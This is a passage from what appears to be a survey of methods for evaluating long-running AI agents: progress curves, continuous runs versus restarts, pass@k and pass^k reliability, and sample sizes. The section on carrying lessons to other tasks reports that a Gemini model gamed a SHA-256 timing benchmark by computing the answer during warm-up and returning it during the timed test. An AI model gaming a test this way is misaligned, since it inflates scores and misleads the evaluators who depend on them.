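ByteDance's researchers also offer a theory of why averages should follow this curve. They treat a task as a network of *score units*, such as tests that a program can pass or steps in a proof. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and an unlocked unit can help unlock others. For instance, a program that runs makes it easier to find the next bug, and a proved lemma helps prove a theorem.

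Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has unlocked. Progress is slow at the start, because few unlocked units can help, and slow at the end, because few locked units remain. If help spreads evenly through the network, the rate of progress is proportional to both shares:

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

Here u measures how far the search has gone. The rate is highest when x is 0.5. The same equation describes a rumour spreading through a crowd, which is fastest when half the people have heard it.

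The last step is to connect u to hours of work. The researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, an agent that reaches one level of difficulty after 1 hour reaches the next after 10 hours and the third after 100. The difficulty it reaches therefore grows with the logarithm of time. Replacing u with log t and solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid.

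Single tasks rarely follow the curve, but the theory can accommodate this. Their scores stay flat for hours, jump, and sometimes never change again. If a task has only a few large score units, unlocking one causes a visible jump. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, and *EdgeBench* reports that the fit's error falls steadily as the average includes more tasks.

But averaging produces a log-sigmoid only if the tasks reach their midpoints at similar times and have similar steepness. If one task is finished and the agent cannot start another, their average is 0.5, where the equation predicts the fastest progress, yet neither task is progressing. The derivation assumes that tasks are similar enough to avoid this problem. It also assumes that help spreads evenly, which would be false for a task that depends entirely on one difficult step. The good fit does not confirm either assumption,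 because other mechanisms produce nearly the same curve.

| Curve | Typical error, in points | A process that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | Solved parts help to solve the remaining ones |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | Difficulty is the product of many independent factors |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | Growth starts fast and winds down, as in some tumours |
| Weibull | 0.404 | In the simplest case, repeated independent attempts |

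The errors differ by at most 0.014 points on a 100-point scale. In the log-probit account, an agent works through parts of varying difficulty, and solving one part doesn't help with the others. In the simplest Weibull account, the agent just keeps trying. The shape of the average therefore can't show whether agents build on their earlier work. ByteDance's researchers acknowledge that the data can't be used to distinguish between the closest curves. They prefer the log-sigmoid partly because continuous runs beat repeated fresh starts in a separate experiment.

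They also suggest testing the theory by finding where the curve rises fastest on the logarithmic time scale. The log-sigmoid does so at 50% of its ceiling and the log-Gompertz at about 37%, and they expect a peak near 63% for the Weibull. This test depends on knowing the ceiling, which is the parameter the data determine least well. It also needs good measurements early in the run, because four of the five models reached their midpoint within about 70 minutes and later measurements cover only the upper half of the curve.

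For now, the formula is a compact description of an average over many tasks. It doesn't predict how a particular run will go.

### A single run in detail

The gravitational-wave run mentioned earlier shows how uneven progress can be. GPT-5.5 worked with data on the first gravitational wave ever detected, recorded by the two LIGO detectors at Hanford and Livingston. The judge scored five parts: the waveform at each detector (15% each), a chart of the signal's frequencies over time at each detector (20% each), and the speed and separation of the two black holes that produced the wave (30%).

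| Time | Main change | Best score at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Produced a complete analysis, scoring 42.8, then replaced a noisy frequency estimate | 47.1 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Centred the analysis on the moment the black holes merged | 52.3 |
| 4 to 5 hours | Calibrated the model of the black holes' motion | 59.7 |
| 5 to 11.5 hours | Aligned the Hanford waveform and corrected remaining errors | 66.9 |
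| 12 hours | Made small final corrections | 67.0 |

Most of the run's submissions brought no noticeable gain, but many were still useful. Between hours 1 and 4, the agent split the mismatch in the waveforms into smaller problems and searched each one separately. Seven of the 40 submissions in that search brought meaningful gains. The scores for individual parts then showed that the black holes' motion was the largest remaining weakness, and 17 submissions in the next hour raised that part's score from 64 to 89.

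The weights make some discoveries look bigger than others. The 25-point gain on the black holes' motion added about 7.5 points to the total because that part counts for 30% of the score. The same gain on one waveform would have added less than 4. The Hanford waveform later improved by 48 points, from 47 to 95, which added about 7 points to the total. The gains on the motion and the Hanford waveform together account for roughly 60% of the improvement over the run.

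The total also doesn't show which parts of the task the agent did poorly on. Its final scores were 95 for the Hanford waveform and 89 for the black holes' motion, but only 57 for the Livingston waveform and 43 and 45 for the two frequency charts. The agent had stalled on these last three parts, but an evaluator who saw only the flat end of the best-so-far curve might conclude that it was near the limit of the task.

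### Whether newer models improve faster

*EdgeBench* estimates that the amount agents improve in two hours doubles about every three months. The estimate comes from the 18 tasks described earlier, on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 points out of 100. Each model ran three times per task, and the researchers fitted a trend to the two best models available at each release date.

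The eightfold difference mentioned earlier is between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, released 221 days later. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days. The fitted trend is slower because it also includes the models released between them.

More frequent submissions don't explain the trend, because the newer GPT models submitted more often but other companies' newer models did not. Later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new bests, which suggests that they made better use of each attempt.

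However, the 18 tasks are a small and unusual part of the benchmark. Choosing tasks with similar first scores makes it less likely that newer models gain more simply because they start with more knowledge, but it cannot rule this out, since a model may know a technique that becomes useful only after its first attempt. The two-hour limit also favours models that respond quickly. The trend cannot continue indefinitely because the scale is bounded, and a model that starts at about 7 can gain at most about 93 points.

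The trend also differs from the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that agents complete rather than how much they improve while working.

### Diminishing returns late in a run

In the *EdgeBench* runs, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4. It gained 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points over the next four two-hour periods. The log-sigmoid predicts some slowing even for an agent that works equally well throughout, since each doubling of time takes twice as long as the last.

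OWE-Bench provides a similar result with newer models. Cole and colleagues graded snapshots of full-length runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on two tasks with four-hour limits, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory. The hidden score rose by about 9 points in the second hour and 2 in the fourth. The second hour doubles the time worked and the fourth adds a third, so if each doubling added 9 points, the fourth hour would have added about 3.7. Gains therefore shrank faster than logarithmic growth would predict.

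Some runs keep improving after the average has flattened. In the three-hour tests by Li and colleagues, 181 runs gained more than 0.05 after the first hour, and 38 of them went on to complete their task. Models also slow down at different times. On the tasks that did not involve reconstructing a program from its outputs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after an hour. Two hours later, Astra had reached 0.56 and Sol 0.58.

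Cole and colleagues tested whether more time would still help on the concrete and memory tasks by giving 192 finished solutions to new runs of the same models, each with one more hour. Scores rose by half a point on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.0. Sol gained 2.5 points on the buildings and 2.9 on the memory task, while Opus gained 1.8 on the buildings but lost 5.1 on the memory task. The new runs started with the finished solution but none of the earlier run's notes or history, so an agent that had kept working might have gained more.

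## Telling learning from repeated attempts

The best result from repeated attempts can improve through luck, even if the agent learns nothing. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that six tries all fail is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so at least one succeeds 74% of the time. The same effect appears in open-ended scores. If independent attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two averages 5.6 points above the mean, and the best of six averages 12.7 points above it. An agent that wrote six unrelated solutions would have a best-so-far curve that rises and then flattens, much like the curve of an agent that learned from every failure.

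### The equal-budget control

To separate learning from luck, an evaluator can use the same total budget in two ways. In the first, the agent works continuously and keeps its files, notes and feedback. In the second, it makes several shorter runs, each starting from the original task in a clean workspace, and only the best result counts. Nothing carries over between the short runs, so their only advantage is repeated sampling. If the continuous run still scores higher, the agent benefited from keeping its earlier work.

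The result depends on how the best short run is picked. Picking it in hindsight by its hidden-grader score gives the restarts their highest possible score, but a user without access to that grader could not make the same choice. Such a user could realistically pick the run with the best development score. Cole and colleagues compared the two methods on 21 OWE-Bench tasks, with eight attempts per task by each of 14 models. On the hidden cases, a random attempt averaged 25.8 points, the attempt with the best development score 32.2, and the best attempt in hindsight 38.0. Picking by development score therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a random attempt. It achieved all of the gain on a task about speeding up a graphics-chip calculation, but 7% on one about compressing a record of database changes.

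The evaluator may also want to compare the two conditions partway through. After four hours, for example, it is fair to compare a continuous run with the best of two 2-hour attempts. *EdgeBench* estimates this best-of-two score by averaging the higher score over every possible pair of attempts. If six attempts score 20, 25, 30, 30, 35 and 40, their mean is 30, the average best of two is 34.3, the average best of three is 36.5, and the best of six is 40. With pass/fail scores, the same calculation gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

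### One 12-hour run against six 2-hour runs

ByteDance's researchers ran this control with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 *EdgeBench* tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of six separate 2-hour runs averaged 36.1. The researchers used the judge's scores to pick the best short run, so poor selection can't explain the 6.9-point difference. Opus did better in the long run because it could build on its earlier work.

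The short runs still reached 84% of the continuous score. An agent can learn a lot within two hours, and both conditions include that learning. The 6.9 points therefore measure only the value of keeping work for longer than two hours. Even shorter runs would probably have scored lower, making the measured benefit of experience larger. The test covers only one model and about an eighth of the benchmark.

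### One full-length run against two half-length runs

Cole and colleagues ran a larger test with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. They compared one run at the full time limit with two independent runs at half the limit. Of the two short runs, they submitted the one with the better development score. Each model repeated this comparison 48 times per task, for 1,440 runs in total. The researchers again mixed the launches of the two conditions.

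The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the run chosen from two half-length runs (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, and choosing the better of two reduced that gap by 4.0 points. Even when the hidden grader picked the better half-length run, the full-length run scored 3.4 points higher.

The table shows average rewards by task, multiplied by 100. These are rewards before normalisation, which would change only the aircraft row.

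| Task | One full-length run | One half-length run | Better of two, by development score | Better of two, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a language model's context | 53.3 | 35.5 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Concrete buildings | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Aircraft design | 63.0 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 36.0 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| Arranging functions in memory | 64.4 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 67.8 |

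The full-length run clearly led on the first three tasks and roughly tied on the last two. On the tied tasks, the better of the two short runs scored higher than the full-length run, so the short runs could have won there if the agent had a better way to choose between them.

The two conditions used similar amounts of work. Depending on the model and task, two half-length runs together took between 0.91 and 1.06 times as many hours as one full-length run. On the aircraft task, the short runs had an advantage because each run came with twelve test flights, so two runs had twenty-four.

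However, a full-length run can win for reasons other than learning. Every restart must read the instructions and build a first working version again. Some work, such as training a language model, also needs uninterrupted time, and a half-length run may only have room for a shorter training run. As the experiments on stated limits showed, Opus also plans less work when it has less time, even if it never reaches the limit. The control measures the combined effect of all these factors.

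Comparing the two at an equal budget also doesn't show whether more restarts would eventually catch up. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examined this for written reasoning by the small model Ministral-3. In all nine cases where the budgets could be matched, continuing the model's own reasoning succeeded more often than starting again. But in 11 of 13 cases, a restart with a large enough budget reached the same success threshold. The earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens, with little sign that it led to answers the model couldn't otherwise reach. The same could be true of an agent's 12-hour run. An evaluator could check by giving the restarts two or three times the budget.

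### When several short attempts do better

Splitting a budget in two involves a trade-off. Each run gets less time, but the evaluator can choose between two results. If scores follow a bell curve, two half-length runs beat one full-length run when

0.56 × r × s > F − h.

F is the average score of a full-length run, h is the average score of a half-length run, and s is the standard deviation of the half-length runs' scores. r is the correlation between the score used to choose a run and the hidden score, and it equals 1 when the hidden score itself is used to choose. For four quarter-length runs, the factor is 1.03 instead of 0.56, and h is the average score of a quarter-length run.

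In the test by Cole and colleagues, F − h was 9.7 points. Choosing the best half-length run in hindsight added 6.3 points, which implies that the half-length scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. They would have needed a standard deviation of about 17 for the best half-length run to match the full-length run. These estimates are rough because they treat ten different combinations of model and task as one.

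Short attempts therefore make more sense when results vary a lot between runs, when the agent can test its own work reliably, and when extra hours add little. A long run is better when the work builds up gradually or takes a long time to set up.

The best way to divide time between attempts also depends on the agent. Cole and colleagues report that on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, some agents scored higher with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. Those agents are long out of date, but newer models differ in the same way. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 equal amounts of graphics-processor time on six *Infrathon* tasks, as one long run, two half-length runs or four quarter-length runs. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Opus did better with short runs on three.

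The type of task mattered too. The best of four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's score when the task was to speed up a single calculation, 96.9% for one component of a larger program, and 77.3% for a complete system that trains or runs AI models. An agent working on a complete system has more parts to understand and more bottlenecks to remove one after another, so it probably loses more by restarting. There were only two tasks of each type, though, and each comparison relied on a single long run.

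Very long sessions can become unproductive. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster at first than independent sampling would have, but later fell behind it, so several shorter sessions could beat one long session on the same budget. One reason is that an agent repeatedly uses part of its budget to reread a growing history, which can also make its behaviour worse. In another run, agents working on graphics-chip code repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and then waited, even when the harness prompted them to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the same conversation in which it had decided to stop.

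Restarts also help when agents quit early. Zheng and colleagues analyzed recorded runs from AUTOLAB and from FrontierSWE, a set of 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both benchmarks recorded scores during the runs, so the researchers could calculate what score a harness would have reached by stopping one run at a given moment and starting another. Starting a new run whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result, raised scores by 4.4 points on AUTOLAB and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. These gains came from using time that the agent would have left unused.

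By contrast, replacing a run that was still working with a fresh one after a tenth of the budget lowered scores by 5.8 and 5.1 points. On AUTOLAB, continuing a run scored 6.2 points higher than restarting, even when the run had gone 30% of the budget without improving. A long stretch without progress made an improvement less likely in the next step, but it didn't make the improvement smaller when it came. Runs that were further behind made larger improvements, so a rule that restarts stalled runs also ends some that could still gain a lot.

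*Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports a similar result for much shorter coding tasks. The harness stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens and started a new attempt with the rest of a fixed budget, so a 75,000-token budget left 55,000 for the second attempt. In 216 of 224 configurations, restarting solved fewer tasks at a higher average cost than letting the first attempt continue.

An evaluator can also use methods that fall between one unbroken run and fully independent ones. ALE-Agent's wide search generated many programs at once but built each new batch on a promising earlier program. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment that periodically copied the best run so far and continued from the copies, which beat both a single run and independent restarts at equal compute. Such methods may give better solutions, but they can't serve as the control because later attempts build on earlier ones.

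### Keeping the solution but erasing the experience

A restart removes both the unfinished solution and everything the agent has found out. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues separated the effects of these two losses, using recorded AUTOLAB runs by seven models. In one condition, the agent continued as normal from a point near the middle of the run. In the other, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the agent the same half-finished solution but deleted the conversation, the agent's notes and all comments in the code. They then compared the next version that each agent saved.

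On the 32 usable tasks, experience improved the next version for six of the seven models. Their average gains, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 lost 0.013 on average because a few of its runs had saved incomplete versions that scored zero, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. In the logs, agents with experience avoided approaches that had already failed and reused settings they had tuned. In fewer runs, experience hurt because the agent held on to a wrong conclusion or kept refining a solution that could not get much better.

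The small gain for Opus doesn't necessarily mean that it learns poorly. The researchers suggest that it may choose approaches well enough to need less help from earlier experiments. They compared only the next version because a fresh agent can rediscover what it lost by running more experiments. The gains therefore show how much experience helps with the next version, and the effect on the final score could be much smaller.

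Two other experiments suggest where an agent keeps its useful experience. The first is *EdgeBench*'s comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with a small and a large context window, described earlier. With either window, Opus could store notes and results in files. If the larger window mainly helped Opus remember old experiments, the advantage should have grown as the run got longer, but it shrank slightly.

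In the second experiment, ByteDance's researchers restarted the agent with an empty conversation at least every two hours but let it keep its files. The agent also had a progress file, to which the harness added the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in a continuous run, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with restarts and 26.1 without. Clearing the conversation did not lower either model's average score, but the effect varied widely by task. GPT-5.5 rose from 77.0 to 97.3 on writing advertising copy and fell from 55.7 to 40.2 on a text adventure game.

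Restarting Opus every two hours with nothing from its earlier work lowered its score by 6.9 points, while restarting the GPT models at similar intervals with their files and notes did not lower their scores. The models and tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the solution and good notes contain most of what an agent needs from its earlier work.

### Carrying lessons to other tasks

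Li and colleagues also tested whether experience on one task helps with another. They picked one source task from each of AUTOLAB's four categories. For each source task, each model read the record of its best run and wrote a short file of lessons on what had worked, what had failed and what might apply elsewhere. It then attempted other tasks from the same category, 19 in all, with three runs per task. The table compares these runs with earlier runs without the lessons for five of the seven models.

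| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most. Its lessons focused on checking the task's constraints and going back to an earlier version when a change failed. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without these lessons, and none did with them. By contrast, Opus spent six rounds applying a lesson about storing results for reuse to a task where the inputs rarely repeated.

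These gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers selected target tasks where the original runs had left room for improvement, then used the same runs as the baseline. Some of those runs probably scored low through bad luck, so new runs would tend to do better even without lessons. A fresh set of baseline runs would have removed this bias.

A higher score can also mean that the model has learned to exploit the test. Gemini's lessons included a trick for returning stored answers. On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard cryptographic calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster.

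All three models tested did better with a short file of lessons from the source task than with access to its full workspace. GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 also did better with their own lessons than with each other's, even though GLM-5.2 is the stronger model.

Experience from earlier tasks may improve an agent's final result less when the agent has more time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of related tasks, either keeping its experience between tasks or resetting it, with 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task. With longer limits, experience gave the agent a bigger advantage on its first solution but a smaller one at the end, since the agent without it had time to catch up. An evaluator who tests only short runs could overestimate how much experience improves the final result in longer runs. The experiment had only three repetitions, so the size of the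 effect is uncertain.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. Pick tasks on which scores still rise in the second half of a run. If they don't, both conditions will finish about level and the test will show little.

2. If there are already several recorded runs per task, start with a cheap estimate. Compare the final score of one run with the best halfway score of two others. This assumes that the agent would work the same way under a shorter limit, so treat the result as a guide to whether the full test is worth paying for.

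3. Run the two conditions with the same model, harness and tools, and launch them in mixed order. Give every short run a clean workspace and tell it its real time limit. Use at least two ways of splitting the budget, such as halves and quarters, because the best split varies by task and model.

4. Plan for enough runs. Cole and colleagues had 480 comparisons and a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. With 50 comparisons of the same kind, the margin would be about 4.6 points, barely enough to detect the difference of 5.7 points that they found.

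5. Record the hours, tokens and money that each condition actually used. If the agent often quits early, the restarts may win just by using more of the budget. In that case, either prevent early stops in both conditions or compare the scores at equal time worked.

6. Report three scores for the short runs: the average run, the run with the best development score, and the best run in hindsight. If the long run beats the third, better selection would not have saved the restarts. If it beats only the second, the agent's own tests may be the problem.

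7. Compare the average short run with the long run's score at the same elapsed time. At that point both agents have done the same amount of work from the same start, so a clear difference means that the stated limit changed how the agent worked.

8. If the long run wins, find out what it gained from. Start fresh agents from its halfway solution, some with its notes and some without, and let them work until the original deadline. The difference between these two groups shows what the notes are worth, and the difference between the group without notes and a complete restart at the halfway point shows what the unfinished solution is worth.

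## Measuring consistency across runs and across problems

A success rate of 50% can describe very different agents. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of a set of tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each try. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check the second one's work after every run. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times and report more than the average success rate.

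### Pass@k and pass^k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 0.5. If an agent instead has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 0.996, and its pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or 0.004.

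Chen and colleagues used pass@k for HumanEval in 2021. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k for tasks an agent has to get right every time.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

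where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas consider every group of k runs that one could pick from the n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4. There are 70 possible groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Since there were only two failures, every group of four contains a success, and pass@4 is 1. The evaluator then averages these estimates over the tasks.

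Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Here it gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, instead of 0.21. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has a pass^2 of 0.25. If it is run twice, it gets no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.375. The formula above gives 0, 0 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.25. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that the bias is always upward for pass^k, and that the equivalent method for pass@k gives values that are too low.

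Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, advise calculating the metric for each task before averaging across tasks. Averaging first would hide the difference between the two agents in the opening example, because both have an overall average of 50%, which gives 0.004 when raised to the eighth power.

The estimates also have limits. They need at least k runs per task, so three runs can't give a pass^8 without further assumptions. Even a perfect record leaves the true success rate uncertain, because an agent with a rate of 69% still has a 5% chance of passing all eight runs. Wang and colleagues point out that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent's first attempt issues a refund, the second attempt is a different task unless the evaluator resets the customer's account.

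### The same average with different reliability

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) measured these differences on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and the harness reset the databases before every attempt.

| Model | Average success | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
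| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra solved more than twice as many tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but few of them every time. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher average than Astra but would be a worse choice for a company that wants to automate a fixed set of tasks and leave them running.

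The pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because they come from the biased shortcut. A task with 19 successes in 20 adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to the total when it should add nothing. The correction would lower every model's figure but is unlikely to close the 25-point gap between Astra and Sol.

Training can raise an agent's average success rate without enabling it to solve many new tasks. On Thinkingbox, further training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found that the two versions no longer differed significantly on pass@5 and were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, which is a real gain for a user who gets only one attempt.

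The gap between pass@k and pass^k is only useful alongside the success rate, because a small gap can mean that an agent always fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, labels its tasks by what the agent should do. GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.54 and a pass^3 of 0.31 on the "go" tasks, but scored zero on both measures on the "divert" tasks.

### Scores without a pass mark

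Open-ended tasks have no successes to count, so evaluators need other measures. The table shows results for two invented agents that each ran one task eight times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, sorted | 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53 | 20, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| Worst run | 47 | 20 |
| Runs scoring at least 45 | 100% | 75% |
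| Runs scoring at least 60 | 0% | 38% |
| Best run | 53 | 70 |

The standard deviation measures the spread between runs, but it doesn't show whether the spread matters to a user. The share of runs above a threshold does, if the evaluator bases the threshold on what the user needs and sets it before seeing the results. Agent A is the better choice for someone who needs a score of 45 every time, and agent B for someone who needs 60 once. A threshold also turns scores into passes and failures, so the earlier formulas apply. With a pass mark of 45, agent B has six successes in eight runs and a pass^4 of 0.21.

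An agent's best and worst scores depend on how many times it runs, because more runs give more chances of an extreme result. Its worst score in twenty runs will usually be lower than its worst in five, so comparing best or worst scores is fair only between agents that ran the same number of times.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, gives an example from an expense-reimbursement task scored between 0 and 1. Across three runs, a Qwen model scored as high as 0.80 and as low as 0.10, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A Doubao model scored 0.10 every time. The Qwen model's best score matched Claude Opus's, so a single run could have made Qwen look like either the best or the worst of these models.

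On long engineering tasks, the difference between a typical run and the best one is also large. Cole and colleagues compared each model's mean score on OWE-Bench with its *best of eight*, which is its highest score in eight attempts at each task, averaged over all tasks. For the seven strongest models, the best of eight was 13.7 to 18.3 points higher than the mean.

| Model | Mean | Best of eight | Difference |
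|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 58.3 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2 | 57.1 | 15.9 |

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points on the mean, and the two are level on the best of eight runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight runs averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The gaps between the models' best-of-eight and mean scores therefore imply that a model's scores on the same task typically have a standard deviation of 10 to 13 points.

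The mean is the right figure for a user who will run the agent once. The best of eight shows what the agent can reach, but the user would have to pay for eight runs and be able to recognise the best one. In the previous section, choosing by development score achieved only about half of the possible gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against reporting a best run as if it were typical. An evaluator can easily do this by accident by repeating a disappointing run and keeping the new result.

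### How many runs and how many tasks

With a fixed amount of money, an evaluator can run a few tasks many times or many tasks a few times. The *standard error* measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For T tasks with n runs each, it is

standard error = √(σ²task / T + σ²run / (Tn)).

σtask is the standard deviation of the agent's true average scores on different tasks, and σrun is the standard deviation of its scores when it repeats the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

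Suppose σtask is 25 points, σrun is 10 and there are 26 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error is √(625/26 + 100/26), or 5.3 points. With eight runs per task, it is √(625/26 + 100/208), or 5.0. The eight runs cost about eight times as much but reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points. Even with unlimited runs it would be 4.9, because 26 tasks are a small sample of the tasks the benchmark could have included. Running 208 different tasks once each would cost about the same as running 26 tasks eight times each, and would give a standard error of 1.9.

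A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting these as 400 independent results gave a standard error of 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the correct figure was 0.073. The resulting confidence interval would be about a third as wide as it should be.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks in general. If the evaluator only wants to know how well it does on these 26 tasks, σtask no longer matters. Running each task eight times instead of once then cuts the standard error from 10/√26, or 2.0, to 0.7. Evaluators should therefore state whether each published interval applies to similar tasks in general or only to the tasks tested.

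Repeated runs also help more when the aim is to compare two agents. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. The standard error becomes

√(σ²diff / T + 2σ²run / (Tn)),

where σdiff is the standard deviation of the agents' true differences across tasks. The run term doubles because both agents' scores contain noise. The table compares several plans, assuming that σdiff is 15 points and the other values are as before.

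| Tasks × runs | Runs per agent | Standard error of one agent's average | Standard error of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 × 1 | 26 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 26 × 4 | 104 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 26 × 8 | 208 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 52 × 2 | 104 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 104 × 1 | 104 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A real difference between two agents has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. The plan with 26 tasks and eight runs could detect a difference of about 9 points, and the plan with 104 tasks and one run could detect about 6. But one run per task gives no information about consistency. If good tasks are available, a sensible compromise is to run them all once or twice and repeat a random subset often enough to estimate σrun and pass^k.

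Writing a long task can take an expert weeks, so some evaluators have only one. Each agent then needs about 16 × (σrun / D)² runs, where σrun is the standard deviation of scores across runs and D is the difference to detect. With a σrun of 10 points and a D of 5, that is 64 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports similar numbers from repeated runs of coding agents on a single task. Detecting the effect of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. The result would still apply only to that task.

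### Bootstrapping over tasks

Formulas like these work less well when a few tasks have extreme scores. The usual alternative is the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For example, the evaluator draws 26 tasks at random from a 26-task benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between the two agents on that sample. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% interval. The evaluator must resample whole tasks, with all their runs, rather than single runs. A two-level bootstrap then also resamples the runs within each drawn task.

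Cole and colleagues found that adding the second level changed their intervals by at most 0.3 points, because OWE-Bench scores vary far more between tasks than between runs. The 95% intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 (46.2 to 63.0) and GPT-6 Astra (36.5 to 51.9) overlap, and combining them as if the agents had worked on different tasks would give an interval of −1 to 22 points for Fable's lead. Pairing the scores by task narrows this to 3.7 to 17.1 points, so the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

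It also helps to look at the differences on individual tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of those tasks. A lead that depends on a single task could easily disappear if different tasks were selected or if the agents repeated that task.

### When one run cannot rank agents

Many published rankings rely on one run per task, including the main ranking on Accelerate Bench, in which agents speed up 32 programs. Liu and colleagues also ran two of the 16 agents twice more. The overall score had a standard deviation across runs of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Some of this variation comes from the grader, since scoring the same programs again changed the overall score by about 1.5 points.

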